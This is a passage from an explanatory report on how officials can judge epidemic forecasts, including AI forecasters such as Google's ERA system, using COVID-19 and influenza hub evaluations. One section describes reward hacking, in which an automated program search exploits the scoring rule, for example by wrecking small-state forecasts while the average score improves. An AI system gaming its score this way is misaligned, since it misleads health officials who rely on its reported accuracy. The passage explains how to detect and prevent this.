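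The individual models were erratic. Each had the best forecast for some place and week, and several often ranked near the top but also often near the bottom. The ensemble had the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. For an official who needs a usable number every week, that consistency is probably more useful than an occasional best forecast.

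Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, with 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. The baseline's average WIS also worsened, from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. A forecaster's relative WIS can therefore improve further ahead even as its forecasts become less accurate, so an official should look at the plain WIS as well.

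### Forecasts of cases

The record for cases is much weaker. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for counties, states and the whole country, which teams had submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline. At national level, 11 did. (The paper's abstract states that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which its own results do not support.)

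Most teams' prediction intervals were also far too narrow. Coverage of the 95% intervals, the share that contained the actual case count, was as low as 23% for one team, and only one team reached 90% at every geographical scale. Coverage fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble had the same problem, although it was among the better forecasters. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of its 95% intervals for the states and territories contained the case count even one week ahead.

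The baseline beat so many teams because its prediction intervals were wider than theirs. Its flat line is wrong whenever an epidemic grows or shrinks, but many teams that predicted the direction better still lost because their intervals were too narrow.

The one team with good coverage at every scale, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine learning models and chose their weights by hand each week. It had the best case forecasts by most measures. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record doesn't show how it would have done in two of the three waves in which the other forecasts did worst. An official who compares an AI's record with someone else's should check that both cover the same difficult periods.

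In September 2021, the hub dropped case forecasts beyond one week and hospital forecasts beyond 14 days from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, as Cramer and colleagues report in their description of its dataset. By the end of December, the CDC had stopped posting case forecasts. The AI's forecast in the invented state is for hospital admissions in a week that ends 12 days later, just within the hub's 14-day limit.

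European results show the same contrast. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 29 models and an ensemble for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble's scores were better than 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. Its median relative WIS was 0.71, while the models' median was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble's case forecasts had about the right coverage one week ahead but became increasingly overconfident at longer horizons. Its 95% intervals for deaths stayed well calibrated up to four weeks ahead.

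The German and Polish study was smaller, with 13 teams and ten weeks in late 2020. Bracher and colleagues found that their ensemble performed well, but some individual models did slightly better, including a German model for cases in Germany. The table gives the relative WIS of the ensembles in both projects (the German and Polish figures are the ensemble's mean WIS divided by the baseline's).

| Target | One week ahead | Further ahead |
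|---|---|---|
| Cases, 32 European countries | 0.62 | 0.90 (four weeks) |
| Deaths, 32 European countries | 0.69 | 0.76 (four weeks) |
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 (two weeks) |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 (two weeks) |
| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 (two weeks) |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 (two weeks) |

Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's forecast of German cases was hardly better than assuming no change. But the evaluation covered only ten weeks, and a long plateau in German cases favored the no-change assumption.

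### Why deaths were easier to forecast

People who die of COVID-19 have usually appeared in the case count weeks earlier, so recent cases can help forecast deaths. Nearly all the models of US deaths used them. Case forecasters have no equally good early signal. Lopez and colleagues note that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly, and that studies of wastewater gave mixed results.

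The delay between infection and death also varies a lot from person to person. When infections jump, cases jump soon afterwards, but the resulting deaths are spread over several weeks, so the curve of deaths is smoother and easier to extrapolate. Sherratt and colleagues add that countries reported deaths more consistently than cases, with fewer errors and fewer later corrections.

The speed of transmission also limits case forecasts. COVID-19 typically takes less than a week to pass from one person to the next, so most of the people who will test positive in three weeks have not caught the virus yet. A forecast of how many will test positive is accurate only if transmission and testing stay the same in the meantime, and in 2021 they often changed.

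Hospital admissions come after cases and before deaths, so recent cases give some warning of admissions, but less than they give of deaths. Lopez and colleagues point to French forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations that used local case reports and did well. In the invented state, the official should ask whether the AI had access to case counts. If it was given only past admissions, it lacked the information that made the better COVID-19 forecasts possible.

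### Failure at turning points

Forecasts of both deaths and cases were too low while an epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking. Cramer and colleagues found that in some waves of deaths, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained it at least 95% of the time but were very wide.

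For cases, Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into four phases (increasing, peak, decreasing and low) and checked how often a team gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, when the rise was about to end. The CDC posted the last case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron began to spread rapidly. These forecasts had the worst scores of the period, and in most places the count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

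Part of the reason is that many models extend the trend in recent case counts, and a change in transmission may not show up in those counts until after the next week's forecast has gone out. The data also often leaves out the causes of a turn, such as a new variant, a new rule or a change in people's habits. Only 3 of the 26 case models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Even after a major change has begun, its effect may be hard to interpret. In Germany in November 2020, cases rose more slowly than almost every model had predicted, and nobody could be sure whether the virus was spreading more slowly or laboratories had run out of testing capacity.

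Forecasts can also miss a change in trend when totals hide what is happening to the people most at risk. In December 2020, most models predicted too few deaths in Germany. Total cases had been flat, but cases among the oldest people were still rising, and most of the models did not account for age.

People did comparatively well when trends changed. EpiExpert, one entry in the German and Polish study, averaged the predictions of experts and lay people, who set each forecast's centre and width in a web application. It performed well on average after such changes, probably because its participants knew about new restrictions before these affected the counts. A language model that can read the news might in principle do the same, but that is a guess until someone scores its forecasts. A follow-up to the study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*,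 covered January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March was still hard to predict.

These failures matter because officials most need forecasts just before a wave arrives, when the forecasts were least reliable. That is when they have to open wards or cancel operations. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a warning of 1,200 admissions makes people stay at home and only 900 are admitted, the forecaster will get a poor score even though the warning was useful.

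Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring forecasters only on the weeks later identified as an epidemic's turning points. This rewards anyone who predicts a dramatic change every week, because the false alarms in all the other weeks go uncounted.

### How an ensemble combines forecasts

The hubs built their ensembles one quantile at a time. They averaged the medians from all the models, then did the same for the 97.5% quantile and all the others. The average can be the mean or the middle value, and the choice matters a lot when a model goes wrong.

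Suppose the rival ensemble in the invented state got its median of 800 admissions from five models with medians of 500, 700, 800, 950 and 1,100. Their mean is 810, so either method would work. If a software error then makes the last team submit 11,000 instead of 1,100, the mean rises to 2,790 but the median stays at 800.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, show an example of such errors from February 2021, when forecasts for Ohio differed by several orders of magnitude after the state reported a backlog of deaths in a single week. The US hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and the European hub did so a year later. Sherratt and colleagues later compared the two methods on all their data. For one-week forecasts of deaths, the equally weighted mean scored 1.81 relative to the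 baseline and the equally weighted median scored 0.61, where lower is better.

The median also has drawbacks. It treats a lone correct warning the same way as a software fault. If the fifth model had raised its forecast from 1,100 to 2,000 because it had detected a new variant, the ensemble forecast would still have been 800. With few models, the median can also produce oddly shaped distributions. One German and Polish ensemble forecast had a 25% quantile almost equal to its median, placing a quarter of the probability in a tiny range.

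Averaging quantiles, by either method, also hides disagreement. If one model's 95% interval is 400 to 600 admissions and another's is 1,000 to 1,200, averaging the ends gives 700 to 900, a range that is very unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities instead puts about half of the total in each model's range. The 95% interval then runs from a little over 400 to a little under 1,200, and the official can see that the models disagree. Ray and colleagues mention this option but point out that extreme forecasts would affect it, so someone would have to screen them out first. Screening is difficult when an epidemic is growing exponentially, because a forecast that looks absurd is occasionally right.

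An official should therefore ask to see the individual forecasts next to the ensemble. The ensemble summarises them well if they are close together, but if they form two separate groups, the number in the middle may be less likely than the values in either group.

### Equal weights and weights based on performance

It seems obvious that better models should count for more. To test this, Ray and colleagues gave each model a weight that depended on its recent relative WIS (rWIS):

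Weight of model m = exp(−θ × rWISₘ) ÷ (sum of exp(−θ × rWIS) over all models)

The number θ sets how strongly a model's past performance affects its weight. If θ is 0, all the weights are equal. If θ is 2 and three models have relative scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, their weights are 54%, 30% and 16%. Every week, the researchers picked the θ that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the previous 12 weeks, and they used only the ten models with the best recent scores.

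On the data from July 2020 to April 2021, which they used to develop the method, the weighted ensembles did better than the equally weighted ones for both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing the method and tested it prospectively from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved the ensemble for US deaths but made it worse for US cases. In Europe, weighting made it worse for both, perhaps partly because many European teams covered only a few countries, which left the weighted ensemble with few models in some places.

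The failure for cases occurred because the weighted ensemble gave more weight to models that had suited the previous phase of the epidemic. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, so the ensemble gave it more weight. When the wave began to subside a few weeks later, Karlen-pypm kept predicting growth, and its score became the worst of all. The same thing happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

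A few models forecast deaths well most of the time, so past scores were a fair guide to future ones. The US hub adopted the weighted ensemble for deaths in November 2021. Two months later it limited any single model's weight to 30%, after a test on past forecasts showed that a limit of this size would have greatly improved the ensemble's case forecasts. Ray and colleagues recommend the equally weighted median as a good general choice, and a weighted ensemble when some forecasters have a stable record.

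Other comparisons mostly support them. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) tested several ways of combining forecasts of US deaths over about 18 months. For weekly deaths, weighting models by their past scores gave 95% intervals that were almost 12% better than those from a simple mean, and the median was about 7% better than the mean over all intervals. For cumulative deaths, the median was the most accurate method overall.

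Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reanalysed the European hub's data for five countries, building ensembles from every eligible combination of available models. Most of the improvement came as ensembles grew from two models to four. Choosing the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the past four weeks brought no consistent benefit over using all of them. Mixing different types of model also brought no consistent benefit. They recommend collecting around four to six models and taking the unweighted median.

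That result is encouraging for a health department, which can find four forecasts more easily than forty. But the European pool contained no near-identical models and none that were clearly bad throughout, so the result does not extend to those cases. Six answers from the same chatbot would be very different from six models by separate teams, because the answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

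### Weighting by tested calibration

WIS rewards forecasters both for being close to the outcome and for stating their uncertainty accurately. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) gave priority to accurate uncertainty. The study applied Roger Cooke's method for weighting human experts to 22 individual models, using their four-week-ahead forecasts of US deaths for 2021.

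The method tests whether outcomes fall within a forecaster's predicted ranges as often as they should. It uses five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%), which divide the possible outcomes into six ranges. Over 20 weeks, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about 1, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 1 outcomes in these ranges. An overconfident one might see 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, with far too many at the extremes. The calibration score is the probability, from a standard statistical test, that a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly by chance. In this example, it is about 3%. A model's weight is its calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow its forecasts are, and models below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, while the measure of narrowness can differ by a factor of about three, so narrow forecasts cannot make up for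 poor calibration.

By this standard, most models did worse than the baseline, whereas most had beaten it on WIS in the hub's own evaluation. The two evaluations covered different periods and models, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap, because a calibration test strongly favours the baseline's wide intervals. Colonna and colleagues also found that accurate central estimates did not imply reliable intervals, or the reverse. The ensemble weighted by calibration and the one the CDC used both performed well. The CDC's gave narrower forecasts, and the weighted one was better calibrated across the states.

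An official who fears a confident mistake more than a vague answer has reason to prefer the calibrated ensemble, but the evidence for it is thinner. That evidence is retrospective, and the weights that Ray and colleagues tried also did well on past data before they failed for cases. In addition, the test treats each week as independent. In an epidemic, a model that is too low one week will often be too low the next, so 20 weeks provide less evidence than 20 independent weeks would.

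### The charge that forecasting failed

Some researchers doubt that this record justifies the effort. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which first appeared in 2020, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that epidemic forecasting had a dubious history and that the pandemic had made its failures more visible. They blamed, among other things, poor data, wrong assumptions, results that shifted greatly with small changes in the inputs, a lack of transparency and selective reporting. They were especially concerned about governments imposing drastic measures based on such forecasts without weighing the harm those measures could do.

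Several of these complaints hold up. Lopez and colleagues cite a systematic review in which half of the published COVID-19 models gave no probabilities and about a quarter included no evaluation of their performance. Their own results for cases are hard to call a success. The hubs scored only teams that had volunteered to be scored, and only forecasts for the coming weeks. Their evaluations therefore do not show that the long-range predictions of early 2020, which drew much of the criticism, were accurate.

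The hub teams' best answer to the claim that forecasting failed altogether is their record for deaths. Their ensemble forecasts, submitted in advance, beat the baseline in every US location over a year and a half. The hubs also dealt with selective reporting by keeping every forecast in a public archive, including the inaccurate ones. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner did not want to abandon forecasting. They asked for full probability distributions and for constant reappraisal of models against their results, which is close to what the hubs did, so the two sides disagree less about method than the title suggests. The title is wrong about deaths a few weeks ahead, but not far off about cases beyond a week or two in a growing epidemic.

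### Influenza admissions since the pandemic

Since 2013, the CDC has also run FluSight, an influenza forecasting project with roughly 30 teams in the 2024–25 season. The teams currently forecast weekly hospital admissions, the same quantity as in the invented state. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for FluSight's equally weighted median ensemble in three seasons. At state and territory level, dividing the ensemble's score by the baseline's gives a relative WIS of about 0.73 in 2022–23, 0.74 in 2023–24 and 0.60 in 2024–25. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 81%, 92% and 91% of the time in those seasons. The low figure of 81% is from 2022–23, when influenza arrived unusually early.

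These results are better than those for COVID-19 cases, but influenza is easier to forecast because it returns every winter and researchers have many past seasons to learn from. With a new pathogen, they would have neither a yearly pattern nor past seasons to rely on.

Frutos and colleagues also tried weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. In every season, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but not always the same one. The weighted median trained on six weeks beat the unweighted one in the first two seasons but did worse in the third, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. The researchers think the unweighted median may still be the better choice for now. Combining models also doesn't guarantee success. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a US West Nile virus project in which the historical average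 beat most of the models and the ensemble.

### What a good average score allows an official to infer

Suppose the AI in the invented state had filed forecasts of admissions for 40 weeks, and its scores matched those of the hub's ensemble for deaths, with a relative WIS of 0.61 and 95% intervals that contained the outcome 90% of the time. The official could reasonably conclude that the AI is a better source than the latest count, but only for this target, state and horizon. COVID-19 forecasts that were good for deaths were not good for cases, and forecasts tended to be worse for counties than for states and less accurate four weeks ahead than one.

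An official cannot conclude from a good relative WIS that a model's intervals are reliable. In the US evaluation of deaths, USC-SI_kJalpha had a relative WIS of 0.75, among the best of the 28 models, but its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 52% of the time. Anyone who used the upper end of those intervals to plan for a bad week would have had too few beds far more often than intended.

Even the coverage of 90% could mislead. Four of the 40 outcomes fell outside the interval, and if admissions were growing quickly in ten of the 40 weeks, all four misses could have happened then. Coverage would then be 100% in the quiet weeks and 60% in the growing ones, and the lower figure would be the relevant one now, because the AI forecasts that the state's epidemic will grow by half each week. To check whether coverage was worse during growth, the department should separately score the past forecasts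 made when admissions had already been rising for a week or two. Sorting forecasts by what the department knew when they were made avoids the bias of picking out turning points afterwards.

If the outcome was above the interval in three of those ten weeks, then judging by the AI's record, the chance of more than 1,020 admissions is nearer to 30% than to the 2.5% its forecast implies. Ten weeks are too few to estimate the chance precisely, but enough to show that the department should not plan its surgery around 2.5%.

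## Judging an AI forecaster's track record

Developers increasingly report that an AI forecasts epidemics better than the experts. Such a report can mislead an official even when every number in it is correct, because the result depends on when the AI made its forecasts, what data it had, how many versions the developer tried and which experts it beat. Google's work on respiratory diseases is a useful case because the company published a result on past data, outside researchers critiqued it, and a later version then competed live for a season.

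### How Google's system writes a forecaster

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The language model in ERA writes a program to predict hospital admissions instead of predicting them itself.

The user supplies a description of the task, past data and a scoring rule, here the WIS. The language model writes a program, and ERA runs it and scores its forecasts. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far and gives it back to the language model, with its score, to rewrite. After hundreds of rounds, ERA keeps the program with the best score.

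A method called tree search decides which program to rewrite next. ERA picks the one with the highest value of:

Rank + c × (1/n) × √N ÷ (1 + v)

In the formula, n is the number of programs so far, v counts how many times ERA has rewritten this program or one of its descendants, N is the total of these counts, and c is a constant that the team set to 1. Rank is higher for programs with better scores, so it favours those programs, while the rest of the formula favours programs that ERA has rarely tried to improve. ERA keeps every old program, so it can go back to one when its recent rewrites stop improving the score. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

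The team also gave the language model short descriptions of eight models from the US COVID-19 hub and had it combine them in pairs. The successful combinations often joined a historical average, or a statistical model of recent trends, with something more complex. ERA's forecasts therefore rest partly on the human teams' ideas, so describing the contest as "AI against experts" is slightly misleading.

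ERA produces ordinary code, which anyone can rerun, unlike a chatbot's answer. But one referee warned in the review file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that such programs remain difficult to understand and validate. In another report in the file, the reviewers said they had not assessed the public health part because it was outside their expertise. Publication in *Nature* therefore supports the epidemic forecasts less than an official might assume.

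### An 11% lead on past data

Aygün's team tested ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. The forecasts covered the current week and the three after it. For each period, ERA chose a program by its performance over the preceding six weeks. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the hub ensemble's 29.1.

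The hub's ensemble made its forecasts live, using the figures hospitals had reported by then, while Google's programs used the data as of 1 May 2025, after hospitals had corrected it. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the materials from Google's team and sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed.

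| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google and the ensemble performed equally well where the data hardly changed. Google's advantage was largest where the ensemble had worked from badly wrong figures. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28% of the overall difference, and hospital reporting is least reliable during holidays. Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explains virtually the entire gain. Google may still have a small real advantage, because the ratio is already 0.92 where figures changed by only 1% to 5%. But even a small correction helps a forecaster, and Google had no advantage where the data hardly changed.

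A small reporting delay can have a large effect because forecasters extrapolate from the latest figures. Suppose admissions in the invented state rose from 267 to 400 in a week, but one in ten of the latest admissions is still missing, so the database shows 360. A forecaster who assumes that admissions will keep growing by the factor of 1.35 a week seen in the live data predicts 656 admissions in two weeks. Someone who makes the forecast later, on complete data, predicts 900. The second forecast looks much more skilful, although both use the same method.

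Google's paper mentioned that it ignored differences in the data available at the time. An official should look for a similar statement in any retrospective study and ask the developer to rerun the test on archived copies of the data. If no archive exists, the test cannot show that the AI would have beaten forecasters working in real time.

### Leaked outcomes and lucky runs

A language model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to forecast, because text written after an epidemic describes how the epidemic went. A developer can tell the model to forecast as if it were January 2021, but this does not remove what it has learned about February.

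*ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. When prompted to forecast as if from a past date, ChatGPT did about as well as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale". The obvious explanation is that its training data included the past outcomes, although inflation may also have been harder to predict in the live period. The same leak could affect tests on any quantity that people write about, including hospital admissions for COVID-19, which was written about heavily.

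BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* reports that PandemicLLM's developers, who include Lauren Gardner of Johns Hopkins University, encode several kinds of data in a form that a language model can process. This could let a forecaster use information about policies and new variants, which many COVID-19 models lacked. But there is reason for caution, because the developers tested PandemicLLM on past waves of COVID-19. A good score on those waves could reflect real skill, earlier exposure to the outcomes, or both, and a live test is the simplest way to tell them apart.

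Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, tested a small language model on 79 diseases, using Chinese records that go back to 2009 and US records that go back to 2016. The test was broad but retrospective. It measured only the error of single-number forecasts, so officials cannot use it to judge the model's intervals.

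Models that learn from numerical series rather than text avoid some of this risk. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a general forecasting model that its developers applied to European data on respiratory infections without training it specifically on epidemics. At longer horizons, the model had a better relative WIS than the ensemble of RespiCast, the ECDC's forecast hub. That is a strong result for a general tool, but an official would still need to know whether the model received each week's figures as they stood that week, before any later revisions.

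Developers can also get a flattering result by trying many versions and reporting the best. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of a forecaster, all with a true relative WIS of 0.90, and luck typically moves each version's score by 0.10 in a short test. The best of the 20 will score about 0.71 on average. The supplier may report that figure in good faith, but the chosen version will probably score about 0.90 when the health department uses it.

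Google's paper also reports that 14 ERA programs beat the hub's ensemble in a comparison covering three forecast dates. Eleven of the 14 came from a pool of 34 programs, made up of the eight copies of hub models and 26 combinations. If all 34 had been exactly as good as the ensemble, about half of them, or 17, would have beaten it by luck in such a short test. The count of 14 is therefore poor evidence that any of them was better, although matching the ensemble would still be an achievement for machine-written code.

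### The live test in 2025–26

Submitting forecasts before the outcome occurs prevents both kinds of leak. Google did this in the 2025–26 season with a revised system that combined several machine-written programs instead of choosing one. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ensemble consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles in live forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

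Bracher and Funk had just shown that the earlier lead was an artefact, but they describe this performance as convincing and note that Google's entry topped the leader board for all three diseases. They see no contradiction, because Google had changed the method and forecasters' relative performance can vary a lot over time.

CDC's separate evaluation of the influenza forecasts, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), covers forecasts of hospital admissions from late November to May. Teams submitted 53 models, and the evaluation included the 39 that forecast at least 75% of the targets. The FluSight ensemble came seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Shamsi reports that Google says its model came first.

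This is much better evidence than the retrospective result, because Google could not have known the outcomes and did not run the evaluation. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists a Google model, FluEns, among those contributing during the season.

An official should still question a first-place finish. Six models finished above the FluSight ensemble, so the top model was not alone in beating it. An ensemble is also not always the strongest benchmark. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that the ensemble was among the best performers in live forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models.

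It also matters which model the company had backed in advance, because a company with several models can cite whichever one happened to score best. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a scoreboard from a forecasting group, lists two Google entries for influenza, FluEns and FluBoostQR. Citing the better of two models is unlikely to mislead much, but citing the best of twenty could mislead seriously. The official should also ask whether any missing forecasts fell around the peak, since a model could miss up to a quarter of the targets and remain in the evaluation.

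The overall ranking also does not show how a model performed when officials most needed it. US influenza admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December 2025. The FluSight ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. The German models had similar trouble with the peak, and many predicted a decline in late January, but severe infections did not start to fall until mid-February. A health department considering Google's model should ask for its intervals for those weeks.

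### When a system learns to exploit its score

Even in live testing, a system can exploit weaknesses in the score to improve it without doing what the score was supposed to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking. A search that tries hundreds of programs and keeps whatever scores well is likely to find such a weakness if one exists, even though nobody intended it to.

An average weighted interval score (WIS) on raw counts can improve even when a program's forecasts for small states get much worse. Suppose a large state will have 2,000 admissions and a small one 40. A change that cuts the program's error in the large state from 10% to 8% gains 40 points. If the same change raises its error in the small state from 10% to 60%, it loses only 20 points. The average score improves, so the search keeps the change, although the forecast for the small state is now useless. On a logarithmic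 scale, the loss in the small state would be about twenty times the gain in the large one, and the search would reject the change.

Google's team used log-scale measures for this purpose. In controlled comparisons on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that optimising such measures prevented reward hacking. They also added an automated judge that checks whether each program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to implement. Without this check, a program could be labelled a transmission model but only fit a curve to recent weeks, and it might score well until transmission changed.

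An earlier project shows why such checks are necessary. In the supplement to their paper, Aygün and colleagues describe using the same search to model brain activity in a simulated zebrafish larva. Without constraints, the search produced models that predicted well but relied on "statistical shortcuts". It recovered the real mechanism only after the researchers gave it the neurons' wiring diagram. No one has a comparable diagram for an epidemic, because people change whom they meet.

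The supplement also explains that users must design the score and revise it when the search does not reach their goal. Revising the score is reasonable, but each revision made after looking at the same past data is another chance to fit that data by luck. An official should ask how often the developer changed the score and whether the final version was then tested on new outcomes.

The department can also check forecasts that have little effect on the system's score. For a system tuned on statewide admissions, these might be forecasts for the smallest hospitals or for the first two weeks of a rise. If they are much less accurate than the system's average forecast, tuning has probably improved its score more than its ability to predict the epidemic.

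### How many forecasts make a record

Officials often have only a short record to judge, so it helps to know what results luck could produce. If an AI's 95% intervals are well calibrated, the outcome should fall outside the interval in one of every 20 independent forecasts, on average.

| Misses in 20 forecasts | Chance if the 95% intervals are honest |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
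| 3 or more | 7.5% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% |
| 8 or more | about 1 in 350,000 |

Two misses are therefore no reason to distrust an AI, while four are hard to put down to bad luck.

In the invented case, the health department finds the AI's last 20 forecasts of admissions. Only 12 of the 95% intervals contained the outcome, so coverage was 60%. If the forecasts were independent, well-calibrated 95% intervals would almost never miss eight times out of 20.

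The weekly forecasts are not quite independent. Each covers two weeks, so consecutive forecasts share some of the same days, and one surprise can cause several misses in a row. As an extreme case, suppose the 20 weeks were five separate four-week periods, and the intervals either all held or all missed within each period. The eight misses would then amount to two bad periods out of five. Intervals of the right width would produce two or more bad periods 2.3% of the time. The department can still conclude that the AI's intervals are too narrow, but it should not quote the odds of 1 in 350,000.

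Forecasts for many places in the same week are a bigger problem, because they make a record look far longer than it is. A new variant or a cold spell can push admissions above the forecast interval in dozens of states at once. If the misses of n forecasts have a pairwise correlation of r, the forecasts carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. A supplier who advertises 1,000 forecasts, from 50 states over 20 weeks, may have the equivalent of about 60 independent ones, and fewer after allowing for the overlap between weeks.

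Officials can also detect bad intervals with far fewer forecasts than they need to confirm good ones. Suppose all 20 of the AI's intervals had contained the outcome. An AI whose intervals miss 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result. To establish with the same confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%, the department would need 59 independent forecasts without a miss, which is more than a year of weekly forecasts. In a new epidemic, officials will often have to decide before even a good AI could have built up that record.

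The number of separate seasons or waves matters more than the number of weeks when comparing an AI with other forecasters. The FluSight evaluation covers more than 1,300 combinations of week and jurisdiction, but only one national peak. If an AI and another forecaster are equally good, the AI has a one in eight chance of winning three seasons in a row and a one in 32 chance of winning five. Counting only wins is a strict standard, since the size of a lead also carries information. But *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* supports some strictness, because it found that models' performance varied by season and that no type of model consistently did best.

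Google's live record covers three diseases over one winter. This winter, flu has arrived unusually early. The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers reports in *Outbreak Outlook* (2026) that 11.3% of US influenza tests were positive in mid-November 2026, compared with less than 2% in the same week a year before. In the last unusually early season, 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's coverage fell to 81%. If Google's model does well again this winter, that will add more to its record than doing well in another season like the last one would.

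### New pathogens, new versions and other questions

Officials will most want an AI's help with a disease that has no past data. The RSV forecasts are somewhat encouraging because Google's system had little past data to learn from. Martinson and colleagues call this a "cold start" and report that the system handled it successfully. But RSV is a familiar virus that returns in most winters, and many people have some immunity to it, so forecasting it from little data is easier than forecasting a new disease that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

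In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026), Osthus, Murph and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained deep learning models on records of other diseases, simulated outbreaks, or both, but not on any COVID-19 data. They then used the models to forecast COVID-19 cases one to four weeks ahead for US states and Puerto Rico, from June 2020 to December 2022.

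All eight versions beat the baseline, which most of the human teams had failed to do for state-level cases. The versions' relative WIS ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, and several also beat the US hub's four-week ensemble. Models trained only on simulated outbreaks generally did better than those trained only on real ones, and combining the two worked best. Information about variants also helped. At the peak of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, models that made a separate forecast for each variant correctly predicted a steep fall, while those that used only total cases predicted a flat or slightly falling curve.

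The study makes it credible that an AI could help from the start of a new epidemic. But it was a retrospective test, designed by researchers who already knew how COVID-19 had spread. In a real emergency, counts of each variant would also arrive late, because laboratories need time to sequence samples. The forecast intervals of all eight versions were also too narrow. They contained the actual outcome about as often as stated one week ahead, but less often than stated by four weeks. An official facing a new pathogen might reasonably take such a model's central forecast seriously but distrust its intervals.

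A new version of an AI raises a similar question, even for a familiar disease. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA with five different language models on an influenza task. The best WIS was 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 22% lower, while repeated runs typically varied by about one point. That difference is twice the 11% that first seemed to separate Google from the hub. These scores come from the data that guided the search, so they may overstate the improvement on new data. The newer model was better here, but a replacement can also be worse for a particular disease or place.

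The department should therefore start a new record whenever the supplier changes the version. Running the new version on last year's data is only a retrospective test, and a riskier one than before, because a newer language model may have learned last year's outcomes. Running the old and new versions side by side for some weeks is safer. If the supplier updates the language model but leaves the forecasting code unchanged, the old record still applies. ERA's finished programs, for example, can run without the language model that wrote them.

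A forecasting record is even less relevant when the question changes. Google placed first in FluSight with a program that produces probabilities for weekly influenza admissions. An official who asks one of the company's chatbots whether to cancel surgery, or how many nurses to call in, is using a different system for a different task, so the FluSight result is not evidence that the chatbot's answer is sound.

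## Policy recommendations that no outcome can score

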